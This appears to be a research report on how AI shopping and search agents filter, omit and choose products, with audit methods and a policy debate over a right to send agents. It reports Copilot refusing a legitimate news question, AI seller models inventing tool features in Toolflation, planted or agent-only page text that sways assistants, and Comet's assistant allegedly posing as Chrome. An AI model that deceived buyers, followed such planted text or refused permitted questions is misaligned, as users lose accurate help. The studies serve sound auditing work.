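By default, Muse's browser visits at most three shops on the open web for each request. Profound tested this with 50 prompts about one type of product, all from one account. For a typical prompt, Meta's own catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, and the browser found four products from two merchants. Muse then showed the user six products, usually four from the browser and two from the catalogue. Nearly everything the browser found therefore reached the user, compared with roughly one in 30 of the catalogue's products. However, shoppers can buy only the catalogue items without leaving the chat, which may draw them towards Meta's partners.

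Profound sells software that tracks how agents treat brands, so it benefits when brands worry about this. It warns that the file may have changed since September. If the file is genuine, it shows that Meta set rules that leave some sellers out, but not that shoppers paid more as a result. Finding that out would require comparing Muse's picks with all the offers available at the time.

### Advertising and commissions

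OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in five more countries, including Britain and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advert below an answer. OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence the answers. It runs adverts on separate systems from the chat model, and by default the model has no access to the adverts, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

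This separation makes it hard for an advertiser to sway an answer through the advert. But outsiders can't check whether advertising affects OpenAI's other decisions, such as how it ranks products. In March, OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people would also trust a biased answer if they couldn't tell it was biased.

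The published rules can also change. In February, OpenAI said that when several adverts were eligible, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. On its help page, it now says that advertisers' bids count too. Either OpenAI changed the rule or its first description was incomplete. The difference affects only the order of the adverts, but users who rely on the promise about answers also depend on OpenAI to keep it.

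Commissions give an operator a more direct interest in what its user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee but said that it ranked products "purely on relevance to the user" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's current policy is that product results are not adverts and that partnerships don't influence them (*Shopping with ChatGPT Search*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants Muse to earn money from transaction fees and subscriptions (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*).

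Suppose one shop sells the headphones for $85 and pays no commission, while another sells them for $90 and pays 3%. If the operator steers its user to the second shop, the operator earns $2.70 and the user pays $5 more. If both shops paid the same rate, the operator would gain only 15 cents by choosing the more expensive one. A subscription removes even that incentive, because the operator earns the same whatever the user buys. The example shows why an operator might be tempted to steer its users, but it is not evidence that Meta or OpenAI has done so.

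### Personalisation

An agent that remembers its user can leave out results on the user's behalf. In OpenAI's example, a user who once said they dislike clowns asks ChatGPT for dog costumes, and ChatGPT may leave out the clown costumes. OpenAI concedes that the user might have been open to them. It also says that not every available product will appear, and that the first price shown may not be the lowest.

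Most people would want some filtering based on their tastes, since an agent that ignored them would waste their time. But users can't correct guesses they don't know the agent has made. An operator could also use what it remembers about users for its own benefit, for example by showing more expensive products to people who rarely compare prices. OpenAI's documentation shows that ChatGPT leaves things out for the user's sake, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI personalises results for its own benefit.

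### Pages that agents read but don't cite

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared the pages that AI search systems read with the pages they cited. They used data from LMArena, a website where people put the same question to two models and compare the answers. The sample contained 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, by 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. For each answer, the researchers calculated

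gap = relevant pages in the search log − pages cited.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o models | Google's Gemini models | Perplexity's Sonar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no logged search | 24% | 34% | 2% |

The last row means that about a third of Gemini's answers and a quarter of GPT-4o's apparently drew only on what the model had learned in training, even though search was switched on.

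OpenAI's gap of zero may be misleading. About 7% of its models' citations pointed to pages that weren't in the search log, so Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removes many of the uncited pages from its logs.

The operator's design choices seem to explain much of the difference. When two models answered the same question, each extra page a model read brought 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. At the low end, a model read about five more pages for each citation it added.

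But a model can use a page without citing it. The publisher then loses credit and perhaps a visit, while the reader still gets the information. The study also doesn't count pages that the search never found. It is therefore much more informative about credit than about whether operators keep particular facts or sellers from their users. The models it covers are also well over a year old.

### Errors in answers about the news

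The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger check on the content of answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They put 30 common news questions to the free version of each assistant in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them, and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems, such as a cited page that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

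| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |

In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the article it cited, from a Swiss broadcaster, said the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. A user would have had to open the article to find this out. Checking a whole answer properly could take a journalist several hours.

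Missing context is the category closest to filtering, because it covers answers that leave out facts or viewpoints a reader needs. But the pattern of problems looks more like error than filtering. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An operator has no obvious reason to hide a death toll, but this one was hard to get right because it kept changing.

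The study's design also limits what it can show about filtering. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so we can't tell from the answers which sources it would have picked without that instruction. The broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI bots during the test, which rules out one common cause of missing sources but makes the conditions unlike ordinary use. The journalists worked for organisations that want AI companies to give them more control and credit. They didn't rate ordinary search results or human summaries in the same way, so the study has no baseline.

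The assistants seem to be improving. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, and the companies have released newer models since.

### Refusals and government rules

Users can notice a refusal more easily than an omission. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small town was accused of abusing patients. Copilot said the topic was off-limits. NRK had covered the story extensively, and the EBU suggests that a safety rule about abuse had blocked a legitimate question. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round.

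The questions came from what broadcasters' audiences commonly search for, so this rate may not hold for more sensitive subjects. It also counts only open refusals, not answers that leave out the sensitive part. The EBU's companion toolkit lists refusals and false claims about whether a source is available as separate errors. The false claims may do more harm, because a user who believes that there is no source has no reason to keep looking.

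Governments can also make operators filter what users see. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, write that Chinese models have to comply with rules set by the Communist Party. They add that people could get around this censorship at the time of writing, but might not always be able to. This shows that the companies face political pressure, but not how often that pressure changes what an agent tells its user, which may vary by model and language.

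To measure political censorship, researchers could pair each sensitive question with a harmless one that is equally hard. If a model answers the harmless questions well and the sensitive ones badly, ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers could also compare a company's app with a downloaded copy of the same model. If only the app refuses, the company has probably added a filter around the model. If both refuse, the restriction probably comes from training. Western models need the same test, because a company can restrict political answers to avoid controversy even if no government asks it to.

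### Platform agents and advocates

Kapoor and colleagues divide intermediaries by whom they serve. A lawyer represents one client, while a matchmaker goes between two sides and may put their own interests first. In their view, today's big platforms are self-interested go-betweens that also control what the two sides can do. A platform agent would extend this arrangement, because it is controlled by a company with its own stake in the outcome. They call the alternative an agent advocate, which acts only for its user. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does. A real agent can fall anywhere between the two.

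They expect platform agents to win by default, for several reasons:

- Large platforms already have billions of users, and they can study how those users work in order to build better agents.
- They have invested heavily in AI and need to earn the money back.
- They can buy or undercut smaller rivals.
- Younger companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves.

Users may also prefer an agent from a company they already know. Once an agent has learned about someone over several years, a new one would serve that person less well at first, which gives them a reason not to switch.

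The 2025 paper is an argument about incentives, and events since then support part of it. Muse comes from Meta, one of the largest platforms, searches Meta's own catalogue and may soon earn transaction fees. OpenAI now sells adverts. But it also offers plans without them, and Amazon has blocked Muse, so large platforms don't control every agent's access to shops. An independent company isn't automatically an advocate for its users either. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company that starts out on its users' side may later change direction for profit, and that nobody has fully solved the technical problem of making an agent loyal to its user.

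### Isn't this what search engines already do?

People already had a filtered view of the world before agents. Search engines rank pages, social media feeds choose posts, and shops sell the best positions on their pages. Pattison and colleagues therefore argue that agents should be compared with these systems, only some of which answer to the user. If an agent skips sponsored results and compares 20 shops, its user may see a fairer selection than someone who clicks the first link.

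This is a good reason not to treat every omission as wrongdoing. However, people who use several websites see several selections, and each may include something the others leave out. If one agent does all their searching, shopping and reading, one company's choices affect everything they see. Kapoor and colleagues worry more about this combined influence than about any single answer.

Dissatisfied users can switch agents, and because basic ones are now cheap or free, they can ask two the same question before an expensive purchase. But they first have to suspect that something is wrong. The people who got worse prices in Anthropic's office market didn't realise it, and an omission is at least as hard to notice.

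Technically skilled users can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computer. This removes the operator's adverts, hidden instructions and commissions, but not the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and the agent still needs somebody's search index. Kapoor and colleagues assume few people will build their own agent, but they think small companies could use open models to build agents for everyone else. They also expect licences will often prohibit this where it would take revenue from the company that released the model.

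Some filtering is good for users. It can keep an agent from recommending fake shops, and an agent that reads fewer unknown sites is less exposed to planted instructions. Muse's rule against suspiciously cheap listings could be this kind of protection. An operator can keep the benefit and still be open about the rule, for example by telling users that the agent dropped three listings because of their price and letting them look at those listings. A rule that the operator wants to hide from its users would be harder to defend.

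### How an audit could detect omissions

To find what an agent left out, auditors must compare its answer with a list of what it could have shown, drawn up without the agent's help. For a search for headphones, the list could be every shop that stocks them, with prices from the same day. For a question about a local hospital, it could be every article and official document that a good reporter can find.

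Let *R* be the sources on this list, *V* the pages the agent opened and *S* the sources it showed to the user. The omissions are

*R* \ *S*,

which means everything in *R* that isn't in *S*. If the agent shows only pages it has opened, the omissions consist of pages it never opened, *R* \ *V*, and pages it opened but didn't show, (*R* ∩ *V*) \ *S*. The study by Strauss and colleagues comes close to measuring the second group. An audit can measure the first only if it has the independent list.

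The agent's log would help to explain each omission.

| Shop on the auditor's list | In the search results? | Did the page open? | In the answer? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | yes | yes | yes | nothing omitted |
| Shop B | yes | yes | no | the operator's rules or the model's judgement |
| Shop C | yes | no, error | no | a block by the site or its security firm, or a fault |
| Shop D | no | – | no | the search supplier or catalogue |

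Auditors should put the same request to several agents, preferably ones that use different search suppliers. Agents that share a supplier will tend to miss the same shops, so their agreement proves little. Answers also vary between runs, so auditors should run each agent many times, using new accounts with no memory of earlier chats. If a shop appears in none of 20 independent runs, auditors can be 95% confident that its chance of appearing in any one run is below 14%.

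Auditors can separate filtering from error by checking whether the omissions favour the operator. Suppose the agent shows six of ten shops that pay a commission and three of ten similar shops that don't. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. With 100 shops in each group and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The two groups also have to be alike in price, stock and reputation, because the shops that pay commissions may be better. The operator could run a cleaner test by switching commissions on and off at random and checking whether the same shops move up or down.

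Strauss and colleagues want operators to provide a standard record of every search, covering the query, the pages retrieved, how the system reordered them and which ones it cited. They say the software for this already exists. Their results suggest that operators may not record everything, so auditors could include a few of their own websites in the test. Any visit the agent makes to these sites appears in the auditor's server records, so if it is missing from the operator's log, the log is incomplete.

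## What sways an agent's choice among the things it finds?

Suppose an audit finds that an agent shopping for headphones opened every shop on its list, and that its operator takes no commission and has no rule that favours anyone. The agent still has to choose one pair. Researchers study this choice in mock shops, where they can change one thing about a product, such as its place on the page, and count how often agents then pick it.

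### Position, labels and ratings

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a shop that shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and has to pick a good product for a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored". Because these changes were random, differences in product quality can't explain the results.

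The researchers then estimated how much each change adds to a product's appeal. If an agent picks a product with probability *p*, and a change adds *b* to its appeal, the new probability is

*p*·*e*ᵇ / (1 − *p* + *p*·*e*ᵇ),

where *e* is about 2.718. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the label "Overall Pick" has a *b* of 1.06, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%.

| Change to a product that the agent picks 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
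|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 chose more from the first column, Claude from the middle two and Gemini from the two on the right. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales with Claude and GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini. Position still mattered when the agents got a plain text list instead of a page, so page layout alone doesn't explain the effect.

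It is reasonable for an agent to prefer higher ratings, but the agents also missed simple bargains. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

### The first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a longer task in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received.

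Position in the search results had little effect on the best models tested. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. But every model strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer. Agents accepted that offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

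A busy person may sensibly take the first good offer to save time, but an agent loses very little by waiting for two more. If real agents take the first good offer anyway, businesses will gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

Agents also did worse when they had more to choose from, so searching more widely may not by itself help users. Bansal and colleagues measured customers' gain as the value of a suitable purchase minus its price. With 100 search results instead of three, the gain fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list brings in early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents accept. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a normal setting.

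### Which biases have lasted

In a later poster, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affects what the models choose, in different ways for different models. The poster gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether the biases shrank.

Other evidence suggests that position now matters less to capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each choice in both orders. Five small open-weight models took the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. The more capable models chose mainly on price and quality. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mostly when the models were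 set to reason less. Agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page.

Endorsements still sway agents' choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a screen as a person would. Without any nudge, they picked the target product about half the time.

| Nudge towards the target product | Agents without reasoning | Agents with high reasoning |
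|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| The shop has already selected it | 92% | 86% |
| The page says other people endorse it | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the preselected product but slightly more likely to choose a popular one. Favoring popular products may be rational, since popularity is some evidence of quality when two products look alike.

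*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the effect of such sentences in money. The researchers added one to a product's description, then raised the product's price until the agent chose it over a matching product only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six of the sentences, but the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $1.40 to $19 on $90 headphones. Most of the models tested were old by late 2026, so the amounts may have changed.

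In Magentic Marketplace, fake awards and invented customer reviews had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they swayed GPT-4o and some small open models. Those agents could question the restaurants and compare menus, whereas Buecheler's agents chose between two matched products that differed in little except the added sentence. A seller's claim may matter most when an agent has no other information to base its choice on.

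None of these 2026 studies tests whether newer agents still accept the first offer.

### Listings written for agents

Sellers who know what agents respond to can tailor their text to it, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of sales by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few had large effects, including one that raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

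Only one seller rewrote its listing in that experiment. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let all the sellers rewrite theirs repeatedly. One market offered ten real tools that fetch data from Amazon, and a second did the same for Instagram. Each tool had an AI seller with information about what the tool could do and a single instruction to get it selected more often. The buyers, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions, in a new random order for every question. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

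All five models that played the sellers came to describe their tools as better than they were. With four of these models, buyers did about as well as before, and often better, because longer lists of features helped them tell good tools from bad ones. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, claimed features its tools lacked and copied the most successful descriptions until all the descriptions read alike.

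| | Original descriptions | After rewriting by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, Amazon | 89% | about 30% |
| Questions answered, Instagram | 77% | 40% |

A buyer choosing at random would have answered 28% of the Amazon questions. In the Amazon market, the buyers had in effect stopped choosing on merit and took the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. So a position bias that seems nearly gone can return when the agent can't tell the options apart.

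Several of the researchers work for Google, so they probably weren't trying to make its model look bad. The market was harsher than most real ones, though, because buyers saw no reviews, seller names or sales figures. In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when given one extra sentence telling them to claim only what their tools returned. But the seller writes those instructions, and an honest listing may lose sales. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish records of what each tool returns, so that buyers don't have to rely on the descriptions.

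Text written for agents can also affect which sources an AI search tool uses. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage those of its rivals. This technique is closely related to prompt injection. As more sellers used it, the assistants recommended all of their products less.

Honest pages can also rank lower because of where they put relevant information. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found that several kinds of search model give too much weight to the start of a passage and miss relevant text further down. A local newspaper article that mentions the maternity ward's closing date in its last paragraph could therefore rank below a less detailed one that opens with it.

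A site that recognises agents could go further and serve them a page that people never see. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) use software that intercepts a shop's page on its way to the agent and adds a sentence below the product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" Such sentences shifted the agents' choices substantially. A shop could easily make the same change itself, and a customer who checked the page in a browser would find nothing odd.

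### One model, many users

A mild bias matters more when many people share it. Suppose a million people buy headphones from one of two equally good shops, and each buyer or agent has a 55% chance of choosing the shop it leans towards.

| | Expected sales at A | Expected sales at B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the buyers lean towards A, half towards B | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| All use one model that leans towards A | 550,000 | 450,000 |

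In the second case, A sells 100,000 more pairs than B, an equally good rival, even though no individual choice is more biased. At a profit of $4 a pair, B would gain $400,000 by finding wording that makes the model favor it instead. When buyers have different biases, no single trick works on all of them.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because people share biases too, and most look at the top of a page first. A shop can also spread the effect of position bias across sellers by showing each visitor the products in a different order, but this doesn't reduce a preference for certain brands or phrases.

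Competition between models can make their biases diverge again. In one of Tang's markets, Claude Code chose the most capable tool 90% of the time and Codex chose it 8% of the time, though both chose from descriptions written by the same seller model. But models sometimes agree: according to Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) and its accompanying article, all the leading models surveyed had the same dominant first choice in 28 of 161 product categories, mostly software and business services. The survey isn't a controlled experiment, and in some categories the models may agree because one product is the best.

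Updating a shared model can also change the choices of every agent that uses it at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row of Allouah's shop to favouring the top. In all six versions of the tracker's question about AI sandboxes, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice was Modal and GPT-6 Astra's was a competitor, E2B. A company could lose much of its trade this way without changing its product or price.

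### Are people any better?

Human shoppers also respond to position, ratings and endorsements, so an agent's biases matter most where they are larger than its user's. Cherep and colleagues gave the same pairs of products to 30 people and 17 models. Seeing a product first made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose it. A higher rating increased the likelihood by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and a persuasive sentence by 9.9. The effects on agents were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points.

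These figures make agents look worse than they are. If two products are otherwise similar, an agent that nearly always picks the cheaper one is being consistent, and many users would want that. It is harder to defend an agent that reacts strongly to a sentence the seller wrote.

Agents may be less biased by a listing's position than people are. Wadi and Ma compared their agents with field data on human shoppers and found that the agents inspected more listings and were less deterred by a low rank. Allouah's agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other research.

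Kireyev estimates that, at a nightly rate of $250, models would pay between $68 and $1,071 more for a hotel whose review score was one point higher out of ten, with a median of $269. Published studies of people put the figure between $0 and about $61. The gap is large, though those studies used other methods and nobody gave Kireyev's tasks to people. The choice of model also affects what users pay. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, averaged $393.

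### What users can do

Stating firm criteria helps. When Allouah and colleagues gave agents a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost never broke the instruction. Telling agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less swayed by "Overall Pick", though some position bias remained.

Telling an agent to ignore an item's position did little, and warnings don't seem to work much better. Tang and colleagues cite research in which warning buyer agents about sellers' descriptions had little effect. A user is therefore better off saying "under $90, at least 4.5 stars, cheapest first" than "don't be swayed by marketing".

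Users have some reason to choose a higher reasoning setting if they can, because in Wadi and Ma's sessions it made every model that had neglected middle listings neglect them less. But it won't protect users from "best seller" claims, which worked slightly better on agents that reasoned more.

Users who ask for the full list can see the alternatives and overrule the agent, but none of these experiments tests whether they make better purchases as a result. They would have to do some of the comparing themselves, and they have biases of their own.

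Kireyev cancelled out position bias by showing each pair of hotels in both orders. Operators could have an agent's software do the same before a large purchase, and show the user both options if the model's choice changed with the order. This would take little more than a second query, but it wouldn't remove the effect of an endorsement, because the endorsement stays with the product in either order.

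## Should people have a right to send an agent in their place?

A shop that turns away a customer's agent doesn't have to give the customer a reason, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling didn't change that. Pattison and colleagues think people should have a right to send an agent, within limits. Wenger, a venture investor who first proposed the idea more than a decade ago, goes further in *The Right to be Represented by an Agent* (2026). He would make it illegal for Amazon to block people's agents, and he wants citizens to have a right to an agent "in any and all interactions".

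### The argument for a right

Pattison and colleagues argue in roughly four steps:

1. A user is entitled to do something on a platform, such as read an article or place an order.
2. When someone else exercises that entitlement for the user, with the user's permission, it remains the user's. The delegate claims nothing new.
3. An agent that does only what its user could do and has allowed therefore needs no separate entitlement from the platform.
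4. Blocking the agent restricts the user, and a company with power over what people may lawfully do should restrict them only for a good reason, and as little as possible.

Supporters of a right to send an AI agent compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that refused to listen to the relative would override the patient's authority.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, argues in its brief supporting Amazon that users cannot "pass along" their access to an agent once a site has told the agent's operator to stay out. In its view, people may send an agent only if the operator has reached an agreement with the site. A subscription would then be like an airline ticket, which only the named passenger can use.

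The two sides disagree about whether the way people use an account is part of what the site granted them. If a site's terms allow use "in person only", its users arguably never had an entitlement that an agent could exercise. Pattison and colleagues must then use the fourth step to argue that the company needs a good reason for such a term. That argument is more convincing for a bank or a dominant shop than for a small shop whose customers can easily go elsewhere. Wenger similarly argues that competition alone won't secure access for agents, because large platforms are hard to leave and the government is often the only provider. A benefits office may be the clearest case, since applicants can't switch to another one.

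### Three principles

Pattison and colleagues turn the argument into three principles. One, the delegation principle, is that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking. The agent must stay within its user's instructions. An agent that also collects training data for its operator has exceeded those instructions and loses its protection.

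The transparency principle applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. On pages that anyone can read anonymously, however, an agent could show that somebody authorised it without saying who.

These two duties depend on each other. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so operators have little reason to identify their agents honestly if sites then block them. According to Press Gazette, Amazon alleges that Comet's assistant identified itself as Google Chrome. If that is true, Comet broke the transparency principle, even though Perplexity won its appeal. A site that secretly slows agents down would also break it.

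Under the third principle, proportional restriction, platforms may restrict agents only to address concrete risks. Evidence of a risk can come from past incidents or from safety tests, so a bank could restrict an agent before it loses a customer's money.

| Reason for refusing an agent | Do Pattison and colleagues accept it? |
|---|---|
| Server load and running costs | Yes |
| Fraud and abuse | Yes |
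| Safety, such as agents buying controlled drugs | Yes |
| Other people's privacy | Yes |
| Conduct that would be illegal for the user too | Yes, if the restriction targets that conduct |
| Keeping a space for humans | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Loss of advertising income | Possibly not |
| Keeping users' data locked in | Probably not |
| Protecting the platform from competitors | Probably not |
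| Speculation about what might go wrong | Probably not |

Even if the reason for a restriction is acceptable, the restriction must pass three tests. It must help achieve its stated aim, there must be no milder way to achieve that aim, and it must do more good than harm. Suppose a bank blocks agents completely because they might send money to the wrong person. Stopping them from reading balances does nothing to prevent mistaken transfers, so that part of the ban fails the first test. If asking customers to confirm each transfer on their phones would prevent the mistakes equally well, the ban on transfers fails the second test.

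### Must a platform help its rivals?

Amazon built its store and pays to run it, and it competes with Meta and Perplexity to be where people start shopping. It can reasonably ask why it should have to serve a rival's product. American antitrust law mostly supports its position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer sued Verizon for failing to share its telephone network with competitors as a telecommunications law required. The Supreme Court held that this failure did not violate antitrust law, which imposes no general duty to help rivals.

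Pattison and colleagues accept that *Trinko* goes against their position and want legislators to change the law. They also argue that platforms shouldn't control how people access them, because they present themselves as neutral places where others meet and trade. This argument fits Amazon's marketplace, where many other businesses sell, much better than it fits a newspaper or a shop that sells only its own goods.

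Control over access can also cost consumers money. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare-comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. The brief supports Perplexity, but the example shows why a seller might want to block a tool that compares prices. Amazon itself offers "Buy for Me", which buys products from other brands' own sites, according to InternetUA (2026), summarising Engadget. Amazon therefore can't object in principle to software that shops for people, though it could say that it respects shops that opt out.

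In his comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman says website owners need legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. Requiring owners to give reasons for a refusal would address that problem without taking the power away.

### Load and lost income

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Limiting how many requests each agent can make would deal with this, so a complete ban would be hard to justify on the basis of traffic.

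Lost income is a harder problem, especially for newspapers. The News/Media Alliance cites an investigation into local police shootings that cost one newsroom $487,000. Publishers pay for such work mainly with subscriptions and advertising, and they often ask visitors to register in the hope that some will later subscribe. After the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* introduced registration, its rate of turning readers into subscribers rose by 60.4%. An agent that fetches one article is unlikely to register and later subscribe. Publishers also earn commission on products they recommend, but only when people follow the links and buy.

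Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people block adverts, and that publishers can earn money in other ways, such as licensing their work to AI companies or charging agents a tiny fee per article. Such fees have mostly failed with human readers, who don't want to decide each time whether an article is worth the price, but an agent could decide for them.

This might work eventually, but publishers have to pay reporters now. Pattison and colleagues concede that they have no complete plan for funding the web. They also allow restrictions based on cost if publishers lose advertising income before other income replaces it. A newspaper could probably use that exception to charge agents, so a right to send an agent might not include free access.

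### Scrapers, human spaces and unsafe agents

Training crawlers might pose as users' agents if the law required sites to let agents in. Pattison and colleagues answer that sites could still block any visitor that doesn't prove whom it acts for. Digital credentials can provide this proof, but they don't show what the operator does with a page after its agent reads it. The News/Media Alliance says it sees no principle limiting what Perplexity collects or how Perplexity uses that material. Somebody would have to inspect operators' records to enforce the ban on collecting training data.

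Some sites exist for people to deal with other people. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little harm, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who check new articles. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban, and would also let support groups and similar forums keep agents out if they can justify it. This is a large concession, because anyone may edit Wikipedia and the delegation principle would otherwise let their agents edit it too.

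The safety objection is the hardest to answer. Agents can follow planted instructions, collude with one another or spread one agent's error to many others, and some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. Pattison and colleagues reply that they defend only authenticated agents that act within their users' permissions and owe them loyalty. This reply deals better with agents that exceed their authority than with agents that misuse it, because an agent with valid credentials can still follow an instruction planted in a web page. Pattison and colleagues admit the remaining problems are serious and may be hard to solve.

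### Screen readers, ad blockers and human helpers

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. The argument for a right to send an agent also depends heavily on analogies, none of which fits in every respect.

Screen readers, like agents, come between a website and its user. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* includes them, translation tools and ad blockers among the software that could have become legally risky if Amazon had won. However, a screen reader leaves all the choices to its user and doesn't visit 20 shops at once. Some people also can't use a website without a screen reader, whereas most people who send an agent could do the errand themselves. The comparison is much closer for blind people who need an agent because a site works badly with their screen reader.

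Ad blockers are a better answer to the argument about lost income because, like agents, they let people read a page without seeing its adverts. But someone with an ad blocker still visits the site, so the site can still show them a request to subscribe or to turn the blocker off. More importantly, people may lawfully use an ad blocker, but sites don't have to serve them, and some won't show an article until the reader turns it off. The analogy therefore supports a freedom to use agents, but not a duty on sites to admit them.

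An agent most resembles a human helper, such as a friend or a personal assistant. Platforms often forbid people to share accounts with other humans. Pattison and colleagues think this can be reasonable, because a friend may get something for free that they would otherwise have paid for, but they say an AI agent gets no such benefit and would never have been a customer.

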